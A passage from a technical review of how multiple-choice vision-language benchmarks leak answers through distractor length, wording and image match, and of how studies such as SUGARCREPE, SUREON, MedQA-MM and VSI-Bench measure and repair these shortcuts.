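If an object is removed, the place where it stood must be visible, because an object can also be absent from a view when something blocks it.

People then checked every question three times. The first reviewer had the answer key and a plan of the room. The second answered without the key and noted any ambiguity. In the third check, reviewers tried to solve the question by listing objects, spotting something odd in a single picture or comparing nearly aligned pictures, and rejected it if any of these worked. Cao and colleagues state that this check covers only the shortcuts they tested, which is a more careful claim than Medeiros makes for near misses.

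They also tested the most obvious cue, which is how much a view differs from the other three. Choosing the least similar view, as measured by each of 17 image encoders, gave the right answer on 16.9% to 21.7% of the questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. One reason is that the researchers had added views of the unchanged room that look different because of the camera angle.

A solver could also exploit a below-chance score by discarding the most unusual view and guessing among the rest. With the encoder that scored 16.9%, this would succeed on (1 − 0.169) / 3 = 27.7% of the questions. The effect is larger on questions where two objects swap places. The lowest encoder score there was 5.0%, so discarding that encoder's choice would raise a guesser's score to 31.7%. These gains are small compared with the 83.3% that people scored, but using fewer misleading views in the swap questions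 would reduce them.

Cao and colleagues add a control that keeps the options and requires no drawing. A model gets full credit only if its explanation identifies a real contradiction between the views. Under this rule, the score of GPT-6 Astra Pro, the best of six models, fell from 39.7% to 34.9%. Across all six models, 404 of the 1,368 correct choices lacked adequate support. Luck could easily account for that many, since if all 4,632 wrong choices had been uniform guesses, the same guessing would also have produced about 1,544 correct choices. The control is laborious because a person had to review the explanation behind every correct choice.

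## Written options: length and wording in caption, surgical and medical tests

In benchmarks with written options, a person often writes the correct answer by describing a picture, while a program or a language model writes the distractors. If the correct answers and distractors differ in length, grammar or vocabulary, a vision-language model can learn to tell them apart without using the picture.

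### Captions that a grammar checker can reject

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, found an extreme case of this in tests of whether a model recognizes how the parts of a scene relate to each other, such as ARO and CREPE. These two benchmarks pair each image with a true caption and false ones that a program made by replacing, swapping or shuffling words, such as "The grass is eating the horse" and "Books the looking at people are".

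Hsieh and colleagues gave the captions to two text-only models: Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is, and another that checks grammar. Picking the caption with the higher score matched or beat the best of 17 CLIP models, which saw the images, on nine of ten tasks from ARO, CREPE and a third benchmark.

Their repair has three steps. ChatGPT writes the false captions, with instructions to keep them fluent and sensible. People then remove any that are true of the image. Finally, a program balances the remaining pairs of true and false captions. For each pair, it subtracts the false caption's plausibility and grammar scores from the true caption's, and uses the two differences to place the pair in a cell on a grid. Each cell has an opposite cell, where the differences are the same size but have the reverse sign. The program drops random pairs from the fuller cell until both cells hold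 the same number. If the true caption leads by certain amounts in 30 pairs and the false caption leads by the same amounts in 10, the program drops 20 of the 30.

On the 7,512 pairs that remain, Vera scores between 49.2% and 49.6%, depending on the type of edit, and the grammar checker scores 50.0%. The balancing guarantees that these scores, and any weighted combination of them, are right about half the time, because each pair on which they succeed has an opposite pair on which they fail. It doesn't guarantee this for cues that neither score reflects, such as length or words that ChatGPT tends to use.

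Hsieh and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP with false captions that CREPE's program had made by swapping words. On new captions from the same program, its accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 68.8% for a CLIP model fine-tuned without the false captions. On the swapped captions that ChatGPT wrote, the accuracies were 76.2% and 70.8%. Most of the apparent progress in understanding scenes probably came from learning to recognise the program's edits.

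### Surgical answers and their shorter distractors

Even fluent distractors can be identifiable by their length and wording. *SUREON* (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026) built questions about surgical video from narrated lectures. GPT-5 searched the transcripts for moments when the surgeon described what was on the screen, and turned each into a question with a correct answer and distractors. It based the correct answers on the surgeon's words but drew the distractors from its general knowledge, so the distractors were shorter and vaguer.

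Perez and colleagues made two changes. They gave the language model that wrote the new distractors up to 100 correct answers to other questions of the same type as examples of style. They also had three models from different families (MedGemma, Llama and Qwen) write six distractors each per question. A program then drew the final set at random from the 18, always including distractors from more than one model.

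To measure the effect, they ran blind tests, without video, on Qwen3-VL-8B. In the table, "off the shelf" means that they only prompted the model. "Fine-tuned" means that they first trained it, also without video, on questions and options with the same kind of distractors.

| Source of the distractors | 3 distractors, off the shelf | 3 distractors, fine-tuned | 6 distractors, off the shelf | 6 distractors, fine-tuned |
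|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 25.0% | 25.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Original | 57.7% | 81.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Correct answers to other questions | 55.6% | 69.9% | 46.3% | 62.3% |
| MedGemma | 55.8% | 87.6% | 45.2% | 84.3% |
| Llama | 48.1% | 88.2% | 38.9% | 86.7% |
| Qwen | 44.9% | 81.2% | 33.9% | 76.4% |
| MedGemma with style examples | 44.6% | 83.6% | 32.6% | 79.5% |
| Llama with style examples | 40.8% | 90.4% | 29.5% | 88.8% |
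| Qwen with style examples | 41.5% | 78.3% | 30.2% | 73.2% |
| All three, with style examples | 40.1% | 78.9% | 27.7% | 72.5% |

The repair looks fairly successful from the off-the-shelf scores, but much less so from the fine-tuned ones. With three distractors, the chance-corrected score fell from 0.44 for the original set to 0.20 for the mixed set off the shelf, but only from 0.76 to 0.72 after fine-tuning. With style examples, Llama wrote distractors that were harder for an off-the-shelf model to tell from real answers but easier for a fine-tuned one. Mixing distractors from all three writers improved little on using Qwen's alone.

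The mixed distractors closely match the correct answers in number of words, so length can explain little of the fine-tuned model's remaining accuracy. Matching length removed a cue that requires no training to use, but other cues remain that a model has to learn.

### Why training finds more than prompting

A prompted model may already be biased toward longer or more medical-sounding options, but it has no information about which patterns of length and wording distinguish correct answers from distractors in a particular benchmark. For example, if half of all distractors but only a tenth of correct answers end with a phrase such as "to improve exposure", a prompted model may detect the phrase but have no basis for counting it against an option.

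Labelled examples supply the reason. After training, a model can discard the options with the phrase and guess among the rest. With three distractors, its accuracy is

$$0.9 \times \frac{1-0.5^4}{4 \times 0.5} + 0.1 \times 0.5^3 \times \frac{1}{4} = 42.5\%$$

The first term covers cases where the correct answer lacks the phrase, and the second covers cases where all four options have it. With six distractors, exploiting the same habit gives a score of 25.5%, compared with 14.3% by chance. Adding distractors therefore lowers the raw score but doesn't make the habit less useful. A real writer has many such habits, and a model can combine the evidence from all of them.

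Style does not explain all of the fine-tuned model's score. In the row of borrowed answers, every option is a correct answer to some question, so all the options come from the same process, yet the model still reached 69.9%. Much of what it learned must therefore be which answers suit which questions, for instance that a question about a bowel operation seldom has an answer about the gallbladder. The refined distractors should be harder to reject on those grounds, since their writers saw the question and the transcript, but the model did better on them, at 78.9%. The most likely explanation is that it had also learned to recognise machine-written distractors.

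Perez and colleagues preferred the mixed set because it had the lowest average of the two scores, which is reasonable for testing models without fine-tuning. But they also provide 76,061 training questions with the same kind of distractors, and a model trained on them can learn the same shortcuts. The fine-tuned score therefore probably deserves more weight, and the borrowed answers were nine to ten points better on that score.

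### Removing what the guessers get right

The refined distractors still gave clues to the correct answer, so Perez and colleagues also filtered the questions. They had several versions of Qwen3-VL-8B guess the answers without the video. One version had no extra training, and others were fine-tuned on the original or the refined distractors. For the validation questions, they added versions trained with the video. Each version answered each question five times, and the researchers kept a question only if every version got it right fewer than three times. This left 37.8% of the 161,667 eligible training questions.

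The repetition is meant to keep lucky guesses from removing sound questions. A guesser that chose randomly among seven options on each run would be right at least three times out of five on only 2.3% of questions. But models do not choose independently on each run. A model with a firm preference unrelated to the correct answer picks the same option every time, so it is right all five times on one question in seven. Three such guessers with independent preferences would remove 37% of sound questions. The true figure should be lower because the guessers are versions of one model and will share many preferences, but five runs do not reduce it to 2.3%.

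Perez and colleagues applied one more step, which they call hardening, to the validation questions. They trained a stronger guesser on text alone for ten epochs (passes through the data). For each surviving question, a program then drew up to 32 sets of distractors until it found one on which this guesser failed, and discarded the question if none worked.

Hardening lowered the blind score of a Qwen model trained on the benchmark's data from 36.5% to 21.4%. The score of Gemma-4-31B, which was not used in the filtering, went from 23.2% to 22.9%. Perez and colleagues take Gemma's low score as evidence that the questions are hard for models other than Qwen. The comparison also shows that nearly all of the improvement was specific to the model family used in the filtering. Gemma was not trained on the benchmark, so its score is weak evidence of what a different model could learn from the training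 questions.

The search can select a set of distractors that defeats a good guesser because one of them is also true. Six surgeons reviewed 602 of the hardened questions and rejected 262. They gave reasons for 178 of the rejections, and 22.5% of those cited ambiguity or more than one correct answer. Reviewing every question in the final benchmark was therefore worthwhile, although the surgeons' judgements were not very consistent. On 74 questions that two surgeons checked independently, they agreed 70.3% of the time. Two reviewers approving questions at random, each at the overall rate of 56.5%, would agree about 51% of the time.

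Leading models can still answer some of the 340 final questions without the video. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.2% with the video and 31.8% without it, and GPT-5.1 scored 46.8% and 25.8%. Guessing would score 14.6%. After correcting for chance, Gemini's score without the video was 46% of its score with it. On the 37 questions about the reason for an action, Gemini got one more right without the video than with it. Surgeons scored only 35.1% on these questions, compared with 64.9% overall.

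Filtering also changes which questions remain. After both filtering and hardening, 14% of the questions about the state of an organ or instrument were left, compared with 32% of those about the action under way. Perez and colleagues chose similar numbers of each type for the final benchmark, which keeps the mix of types balanced. Within each type, though, the remaining questions have answers that a reader of surgical texts would not expect, so a model that knows what surgeons usually do may be at a disadvantage.

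Removing leaky questions seemed to help with training. A model trained on the refined but unfiltered questions scored 39.5% on the benchmark with the video and 22.7% without it. When trained on the filtered questions, of which there were less than half as many, it scored 48.2% with the video and 19.1% without it. Part of the gain may come from the fact that the filtered training questions resemble the test, which went through the same process, but resemblance alone would not explain why the score without the video fell.

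### Changing one cue and nothing else

None of these tests isolates a particular cue. If models do better on questions whose correct answer is the longest option, length may be the reason, but those questions may also be easier. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with matched repairs, which are minimal edits that each remove one suspected cue without changing the question or its answer. It draws on 7,706 image-based medical questions from six collections.

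Length is a cue in only some of these collections. Across all six, the correct option was the longest in 35.3% of questions, well above the average chance level of 22.1%. But the 35.3% appears to include ties, since the correct option was longer than every other in only 21.6% of questions. A solver that always picks the longest option would therefore score between 21.6% and 35.3%. In MedThinkVQA, a set of radiology cases with five options, it would score 38.5–41.7%, about twice the chance level. In MedXpertQA-MM it would score 14.8–29.9%, so it might not beat guessing.

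For the length repair, GPT-5.4 lengthened one or two distractors until at least one was five or more characters longer than the correct option. It could spell out abbreviations or make wording more explicit, but could not add new medical claims or filler. In an invented example, the options are "Acute myocardial infarction" (correct), "Pericarditis", "Pneumonia" and "COPD". Spelling out "COPD" as "Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" makes it the longest option without changing its meaning.

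Wang and colleagues fixed two other cues. Absolute words such as "always", "never" or "only" can give away a distractor, because few medical statements hold without exception. A correct option can also stand out as the only one that mentions a location, a direction or a source. They fixed this second cue mostly by rephrasing distractors to match, for example by changing "chest radiograph" to "radiograph of the chest".

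They ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each question, before and after the repair. All figures are changes in percentage points.

| Cue | Pairs | Accuracy | Choice of edited distractors | Choice of other distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option is the longest | 306 | −6.58 | +9.47 | −2.87 |
| Absolute wording in a distractor | 101 | −3.50 | +4.07 | −1.46 |
| Location or similar phrase only in the correct option | 101 | −4.77 | +2.63 | −0.69 |

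(The last two figures in the bottom row come from 46 pairs in which the repair changed nothing except distractors.)

Comparing each question before and after the edits has an advantage over a correlation because the image, topic and correct answer stay the same, so none of them can explain the drop in accuracy. The change in which options the models chose is even more informative. They chose the lengthened distractors more often, by 9.47 points, and chose both the correct options and the other distractors less often, by 6.58 and 2.87 points. If the edits had merely made the questions confusing, errors should have spread over all the distractors.

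Another possible explanation is that a longer distractor sounds more precise and therefore more plausible. Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by having GPT-5.6 Sol shorten the correct option instead, with the question and image hidden and every distractor unchanged. Models then chose the correct option 6.79 points less often. In the 71 cases where it stopped being the longest, they chose the longest distractor 4.82 points more often. In 21 cases the correct option came back unchanged, and models' choice of it moved by only −0.27 points, so rerunning the models does not explain the effect. Shortening can still remove useful detail from the correct option, which would lead models to choose it less often whatever the lengths. But plausibility would have to explain the two results in different ways, whereas length would explain both in the same way.

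The 6.58-point drop overstates how much length contributed to the original scores. The repair moves the length advantage from the correct option to a distractor instead of making the options equal in length, so the drop reflects both the loss of a helpful cue and the addition of a misleading one. A third version with options of equal length would separate the two effects.

The effect on a whole benchmark is also small. Wang and colleagues took the 306 pairs from three collections, choosing candidates by the size of the length gap. Even if accuracy fell by 6.58 points on every question whose correct option is the longest, the average over all six collections would fall by about 1.4 points. On those six collections, 13 open-model configurations averaged 54.0% from the question and options alone. Most of that accuracy must come from medical knowledge and other clues in the text.

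GPT-5.4 lost 1.8 points on the length pairs, with a confidence interval that includes zero, while Qwen3.5-2B lost 10.7. GPT-5.4 had written the edits, which may have helped it avoid being misled by them.

The evidence for the other two cues is weaker. Softening an absolute claim can bring a distractor closer to the truth, and the instructions to GPT-5.4 often recommended a different wrong claim instead of a softer version of the same one, which changes content as well as wording. For the location cue, the repair changed something besides the targeted distractors in 55 of the 101 pairs. In the other 46, the distractors' gains and losses imply that the correct option lost only about two points. The shift towards the edited distractors did persist in the 39 of these pairs where the edit had not created a new longest option, so length does not fully explain it.

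### What the experts checked

Five medical experts reviewed 150 of the repaired questions, 50 for each cue. They judged 142 medically valid and had minor concerns about the other eight. The drop in accuracy is therefore unlikely to be due to edits that created a second correct answer.

The experts were less satisfied with the removal of the cues, rating 91 repairs as improvements, 57 as partial improvements and two as no improvement. If more than a third of the repairs left some of the cue in place, complete repairs might have had larger effects. The experts did not rate how tempting each distractor was before and after the edit. Those ratings would give direct evidence for or against the plausibility explanation, and they would be simple to collect with the correct answer hidden.

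### Five per cent where guessing gives twenty

Wang and colleagues also built a set with fewer shortcuts by keeping 1,000 (22.6%) of 4,432 questions from three of the collections. On this set, models scored 12.33% when given only the options, 5.21% when given the question and options, and 26.59% when given the full input.

The three collections have chance levels of 20%, 20% and about 26%, so the new set's chance level must lie between 20% and 26%.

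Removing cues cannot push a text-only score down to 5%, so something in the text must regularly lead the models to wrong options. The obvious cause is the selection of questions that the models got wrong, which also took GPT-5.1 below chance on the MicroVQA questions that Asadi and colleagues kept. Models that consistently favor a wrong answer repeat their mistakes when retested, whereas fresh random guesses would have brought the score back to about 20%.

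To select questions, Wang and colleagues checked that the images were available, scored questions for difficulty and dependence on the image, filtered or repaired shortcuts, and removed questions where a visible medical device gave away the answer. They give no thresholds and do not name the models used for scoring. Still, the results suggest that the selection relied heavily on errors in the text-only test. Before selection, models did much better with the question and options than with the options alone. After selection, they did worse with the question included, as would be expected if the selection mainly removed items that models could answer using the question text.

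The same selection may explain why models scored slightly higher when they saw the image and options without the question (28.47%) than when they saw all three (26.59%). In a set of questions whose text misleads these models, hiding the text should help. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge, Wang and colleagues found that the question text had contributed to only 32 of the 300 wrong answers they checked. Experts agreed with the judge on 92 of the 100 cases they reviewed.

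Selecting questions that models get wrong also raises the share of faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, a competent model will nearly always be marked wrong, so the question will pass the filter. If 2% of the original 4,432 questions had wrong answer keys and all of them survived, they would make up about 9% of the final 1,000. In a separate sample of 70 errors, experts attributed 29 to problems with the question or its data, more than to any other cause. The sample was small and was used to develop the error categories, so the share may differ in the whole set, but it is high enough to justify checking every answer key.

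Wang and colleagues rightly call the set "shortcut-mitigated" rather than shortcut-free. As with Ovcharov's filtered legal questions, a stronger model may still be able to answer many of the questions from the text alone.

A trained guesser would be a more demanding test than a prompted one. Wang and colleagues had already built one for the original collections, a small Qwen model that was given only the options, some statistics about them and the name of the collection. It scored 57.8% on MedThinkVQA, where chance is 20%. A larger guesser that also received the question scored 54.7%, so nearly everything the guessers could use in that collection was in the options. MedThinkVQA is one of the new set's three sources. Training a guesser on the questions left out of the new set, then testing it on the MedThinkVQA questions that were kept, would show how much of that signal survived.

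## Options that do not fit the image, and distractors chosen for difficulty

A distractor can also fail because it has nothing to do with the picture. Suppose a photograph shows a dog asleep on a sofa, and the question is what the dog is lying on. If the options are a sofa, a ladder, a canoe and a hay bale, a model can answer without the question by checking which of the four objects is in the photograph. OrigamiBench's pictures of unrelated designs are a similar case.

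### Answering without the question

In *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025) measured how common this is by running five small open models on three video benchmarks (NExT-QA, STAR and Video-MME) and three image benchmarks (MMStar, RealWorldQA and SEED-Bench). The models averaged 61.11% with the full input and 51.57% when given the image and options but not the question.

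A model might reach 51.57% partly by inferring the missing question. Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that correct answers match the picture better than the distractors do. They used CLIP, which turns pictures and short texts into vectors. These vectors are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Choosing the option most similar to the picture was right 42.1% of the time. CLIP does not infer missing questions, so much of the leak must come from this better match.

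In NExT-QA, the problem comes from how the distractors were made. They are answers to similar questions, sampled at random and then checked by people. A checker who only has to confirm that an option is wrong has no reason to reject an absurd one.

The paper's claim that the bias affects over 80% of questions is much weaker than it sounds, because the paper counts a question as biased if at least one of the five models answers it correctly without seeing it. Five models guessing independently at random would meet that criterion on 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of five-option questions and 76% of four-option ones. The paper reports 84.9% for NExT-QA, which has five options, and 78.6% for MMStar, which normally has four.

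The share of questions that all five models got right is better evidence. On NExT-QA it was 27.2%, whereas five models guessing independently would all be right on 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of the questions. (The paper gives this chance level as 3.2%, which is a hundred times too high.) The models are not independent, but even if all five always made the same guess, they would all be right on only 20% of the questions.

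Kołos and colleagues checked PoVisLE's draft items for this fault by running 11 models on them without the question and reviewing any item that more than about 60% of the models solved. Reviewers could replace the distractors, add options, add "none of the above" or make the question open-ended. A fixed threshold works better for some items than others because the number of options varies. If each model makes one random guess, at least seven of the 11 will be right on 27% of two-option items but on under 1% of four-option items. A four-option item that half the models solve would not be reviewed, although half is twice the rate expected by chance.

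### GroundAttack

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, GroundAttack, keeps the picture, question and correct answer and replaces every distractor:

1. Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes a detailed description of the image or video.
2. DeepSeek-V3, which sees only this text, the question and the answer, writes 128 wrong answers. The prompt asks for options that describe things actually shown but do not answer the question.
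3. A program sorts the 128 candidates into four clusters by the similarity of their text.
4. From each cluster, it takes the candidate most similar to the picture according to SigLIP, an encoder of the same kind as CLIP.

The clusters are there to prevent four versions of the same distractor. These are the average scores of the five models on NExT-QA, where guessing gives 20%:

| Distractors | With the question | Without the question |
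|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.1% | 57.3% |
| Drawn at random from the 128 | 56.2% | not reported |
| The four most similar to the video | 43.2% | not reported |
| GroundAttack (one per cluster) | 42.5% | 26.1% |

Rewriting the distractors and selecting among them each lowered the score by roughly 14 points, and the clustering made little difference. After correction for chance, the models' score without the question was 73% of their score with it when they saw the original options, and 27% when they saw the new ones. Including the question raised the score by about 14 points with the original options and 16 with the new ones. So GroundAttack mostly removed accuracy that did not depend on the question.

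On MMStar, average accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.6% with the question and from 42.3% to 28.7% without it. Part of that drop comes from the fifth option, which lowers the chance level. The original MMStar's designers had selected questions that require the image, but this did not ensure that a model would also need the question.

The new options may contain the reverse of the old cue. Each distractor is the best match to the picture among about 32 candidates, while nobody selected the correct answer for its match. Suppose the correct answer matches the picture better than a share *u* of the candidates, and the four clusters are equal in size and similar in quality. All four chosen distractors then match better than the correct answer with probability

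$$(1-u^{32})^4$$

This is 87% even for a correct answer that beats 90% of the candidates. A solver that picks the option *least* like the picture could therefore do very well. The models' low scores without the question do not rule this out, since nothing in the prompt would lead a model to choose the worst match. Zhang and colleagues could check by repeating their similarity measurement on the new options, but they do not report doing so.

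They also acknowledge that they ran no human study of the distractors, so some of the difficulty may come from options that are true. The example in the prompt may have this problem. It asks what a white dog does after going to the cushion, and the correct answer is that it smells the black dog. One of the model distractors is "Walk towards the black dog", which the white dog may well have done first.

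### AutoConverter

*Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoConverter, a system that does more to ensure that distractors are wrong. It consists of several copies of GPT-4o with different instructions. Five propose distractors, each based on a different source of error: a misunderstood concept, a misread image, faulty reasoning, mishandled data or a bias in the question. A reviewer criticises the proposals, the proposers revise them, and a selector picks the three it rates as hardest.

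In one geometry question, AB is the diameter of a circle, C lies on the circle, AC is 8 inches and BC is 15 inches. The correct radius is 8.5 inches. AutoConverter generates the distractors 23 (adding the two sides), 17 (confusing the diameter with the radius) and 9.5 (halving 17 incorrectly). A wrong choice suggests which mistake the model made, as with TACIT's one-rule distractors.

Another copy of GPT-4o then rates from 1 to 5 how confident it is that the question has only one correct answer. If the rating is below 4, a refiner rewrites the distractors, for up to three rounds. Zhang and colleagues tested four models on MMMU with different sets of distractors:

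| Distractors | Average accuracy | Average correctness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 41.8% | 4.59 |
| GPT-4o with a one-sentence prompt | 46.0% | 4.59 |
| AutoConverter without rating and refining | 37.8% | 4.28 |
| AutoConverter | 40.7% | 4.69 |

AutoConverter clearly improves on the simple prompt. Its advantage over human writers is doubtful, because two of the four models scored higher on its questions than on the human ones. All the scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions and a standard error of about two points per score. The third row shows the danger of pursuing difficulty alone, since removing the checks makes the test harder but also makes questions more likely to have a second correct answer.

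People also checked the results on MMMU, MathVista and AI2D and found that 3% of the questions with the top rating were faulty. In 52% of these, the original answer was wrong. In the other 48%, or about 1.4% of the top-rated questions, AutoConverter had added a distractor that was also correct.

The rate was higher when Zhang and colleagues converted 9,450 questions from 20 datasets to build VMCBench. Reviewers examined all 1,299 questions rated below 5 and a random 1,101 of the 8,151 rated 5. They accepted 51% of the questions rated 1, 63% of those rated 3 and 95% of those rated 5. Wrong original answers caused 59% of the faults. The rest were distractors that were also correct, which works out to about 2% of the questions rated 5.

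The final benchmark has 9,018 questions after removal of the faults that reviewers found. But nobody reviewed the other 7,050 top-rated questions, and if 5% of them are faulty too, about 350 faulty questions remain, or 4% of the benchmark. This matters most for strong models, because if a model answers 95% of the questions correctly, faulty questions could account for most of its errors.

### Hard for one model, or hard because it is ambiguous

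As with SUREON's hardened questions, a search for distractors that defeat a model favours those that are also correct. Suppose 5% of the candidates for a question are in fact correct. A competent model picks a wrong candidate over the official answer 10% of the time, and a correct one 50% of the time. Among the candidates that defeat the model, the share that is correct is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = 21\%$$

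Selection has quadrupled the share of bad distractors. A better model makes this worse, because it falls for fewer of the wrong candidates.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the effect by filtering text questions. They trained many simple classifiers on one language model's internal features and removed the test items that most of the classifiers got right. They repeated this with 18 models on four datasets. On MNLI, a test of natural language inference with three possible answers, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

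The filtered sets were harder for nearly all models, especially those built on the same base as the model used for filtering. They also contained a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators had disagreed. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues note that these changes need not mean the filter is unfair to particular models, because a few lucky answers can change the order when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%.

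Neither GroundAttack nor AutoConverter selects distractors by watching a model fail, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. In GroundAttack, Qwen2.5-VL-7B both describes the videos and takes the test. If it mistakes a cat for a dog, the distractors may mention a dog that only Qwen sees. (It still had the highest score on the new NExT-QA options, so any such handicap was small.)

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoConverter for bias by having GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each generate distractors. The three sets ranked the tested models similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. This is reassuring about the overall order, but a high correlation can hide a large change in one model's rank. If one of 33 models, the number they later ran on VMCBench, moved from first place to sixth, the correlation would still be 0.995. A more direct test would compare each generator's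 score on its own set with its scores on the other two.

### Similarity bands

A designer can require each distractor to be neither too far from the correct answer nor too close to it, instead of choosing the hardest ones. *Keep It in Mind* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for UCS-Bench, a set of 8,114 questions about videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. A typical question is where the kitchen is now relative to the wearer.

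For most of the questions answered in words, a program first collects answers to similar questions and keeps those whose cosine similarity to the correct answer is between 0.25 and 0.92. An option below this range is likely to be unrelated, and one above it may be a paraphrase of the correct answer. But contradictory sentences can also be very similar. "The cup is left of the sink" and "The cup is right of the sink" differ by only one word, so the upper limit could exclude a good distractor. A separate model therefore checks whether any candidate implies the correct answer or follows from it.

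The similarity band doesn't control how well a distractor fits the video. "On the rug in the hallway" can be suitably similar to "On the table in the kitchen" even if the video never shows a hallway, which brings back the Easy-Options Bias. Wang and colleagues report no test with the question removed.

It also doesn't control how similar the distractors are to one another. Suppose four distractors each have similarity *s* to the correct answer and *t* to each other. The correct answer's total similarity to the other options is 4*s*, and each distractor's is *s* + 3*t*. The correct answer is therefore the central option whenever *s* is greater than *t*. If the distractors differ from the answer in unrelated ways, *t* is about *s*².

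| Similarity to the answer (*s*) | Lowest possible similarity between two distractors (2*s*² − 1) | Similarity if their differences are unrelated (*s*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.88 | 0.06 |
| 0.60 | −0.28 | 0.36 |
| 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

In every row, the last figure is lower than the first, so the answer is central anywhere in the band. UCS-Bench then adds a step that could strengthen the cue. The program picks distractors one at a time, choosing the candidate *c* with the highest value of

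$$0.7\,R(q,c) - 0.3\max_{c_j \in S}\text{sim}(c,c_j)$$

where *R* is the candidate's relevance to the question *q* and *S* is the set of distractors already chosen. The second term rewards variety by pushing the distractors apart, which lowers *t*. Requiring *t* to be about as large as *s* would address the problem, at the cost of some variety.

One of the paper's sample questions asks where a phone was before the wearer picked it up. Four of the five options mention the first floor, three mention a remote control, and two mention the ground, more than mention any other place. Only two options combine all three details, and one of them is correct. Choosing between the options with the most common details therefore raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 50% without the video.

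Counting questions don't use the band. Their distractors are other numbers, chosen so that the correct count is the second largest or second smallest of the five. This defeats a solver that always picks the middle number, but a solver that knows the rule can discard three options and be right half the time. The best score on questions about the number of objects was 43.1%. (Elsewhere the paper describes a tool that can offer the correct count and the next four numbers, in which case the smallest is always right.)

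Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5 on the questions and options without the video, and revised any item it got right. GPT-5 then scored 43.7% on the finished benchmark with the video, below several open models. The revision probably isn't the main reason for this low score, since Gemini 3 Flash wasn't used in it and scored 42.2%. More surprisingly, DeepSeek-V3 scored 31.2% on two-option questions about whether something is within reach, where chance is 50%. This could happen if the revisions favoured questions with unexpected answers and the model followed common expectations. Failure to give valid answers could also explain the score.

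### The nearest patches

*VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) compares random and similar distractors on the same visual task. The model sees a photograph with a small square cut out and must choose the missing piece from four options. In the easier version, the distractors are random pieces of the same photograph. In the harder version, a program samples 64 pieces and uses the image encoder DINOv2 to pick the three most similar to the correct piece, with no upper limit on similarity.

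GPT-5's accuracy fell from 60.7% with random pieces to 23.7% with similar ones, and Gemini 2.5's fell from 67.8% to 26.0%, so both were close to the 25% expected from guessing. People scored about 94% on this task, which shows that the similar pieces are hard for the models but rarely ambiguous. GroundAttack lacks a human score like this.

Some of the difficulty comes from small images. When Malagurski Törtei and colleagues enlarged the images from 512 to 2,048 pixels on each side, GPT-5's average on the benchmark's perceptual tasks rose from 45.2% to 56.5%.

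VisRes Bench also has a task that limits distractors by viewing angle. The model sees a street scene with 50% or 80% of it covered and must pick the complete picture from four options. The distractors are neighbouring views from the same street, turned by 10 to 20 degrees. People scored 96% and 98%, so even the smallest turn is large enough for them to see. However, the limits on angle don't determine which way the distractors are turned. When the four views are ordered by angle, the correct one is in the middle if the distractors are turned in both directions, and at the end if they are all turned the same way. Varying its place in that order would keep either position from becoming a cue.

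The missing-piece task has no such variation. The program chooses every distractor for its similarity to the correct piece, so the correct piece tends to be the one most like the other three. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 100,000 images per task, and its score on the missing-piece task rose from 24.3% to 42.8%. The model may have learned to match a piece to its surroundings, or to pick the piece most like the others. Training a second model on the four pieces without the photograph would show how much of the gain comparing the pieces could explain.

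## VSI-Bench: training a text-only model on the test set, and pruning what it can guess

Perez and colleagues had tens of thousands of surgical questions on which to train a guesser, but many benchmarks consist only of a test set. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore train the guesser on the test set itself, holding out a different fifth each time.

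Their main case is VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about videos of 288 indoor scenes. According to *Thinking in Space* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, a program wrote most of the questions by filling templates with the positions, sizes and numbers of objects in 3D scans. Some questions are multiple choice, such as which of four objects is closest to the bed, and others ask for a number, such as the length of a table.

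### Holding back a fifth of the questions

The Test-set Stress-Test has four steps:

1. Split the questions at random into five equal parts.
2. Fine-tune a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and answers in four of the parts.
3. Have it answer the fifth part.
4. Repeat until every part has been the fifth part once.

Each question gets a bias score, *s*(*x*), from a model that was not trained on its answer. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives the correct option. For numerical questions, it is the mean relative accuracy, which gives a tenth of a point for each of ten error limits, from 5% to 50% of the true value, that the model's answer meets. Brown and colleagues then compare the average bias score with the same model's score before training.

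In an invented example, a benchmark has 100 four-option questions about which object is closest to another. A lamp is an option in 40 of them and the correct answer in 30. An untrained model would score about 25% on an ordinary blind test. A model trained on four of the five parts gets about 32 lamp questions, with the lamp correct in about 24, so it learns to give lamps a probability of 75%. The 30 questions with a lamp as the answer then have a bias score of 0.75, the ten with a lamp as a distractor have 0.08, and the other 60 stay at 0.25. The average is 38%, a gain of 13 points over the untrained model.

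Holding questions out of training keeps the model from memorizing their answers. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) tests for the same kind of bias by averaging the object and room sizes in VSI-Bench's own questions and answers. If a benchmark has only one question about the size of a kettle, the average kettle size calculated this way is the answer to that question.

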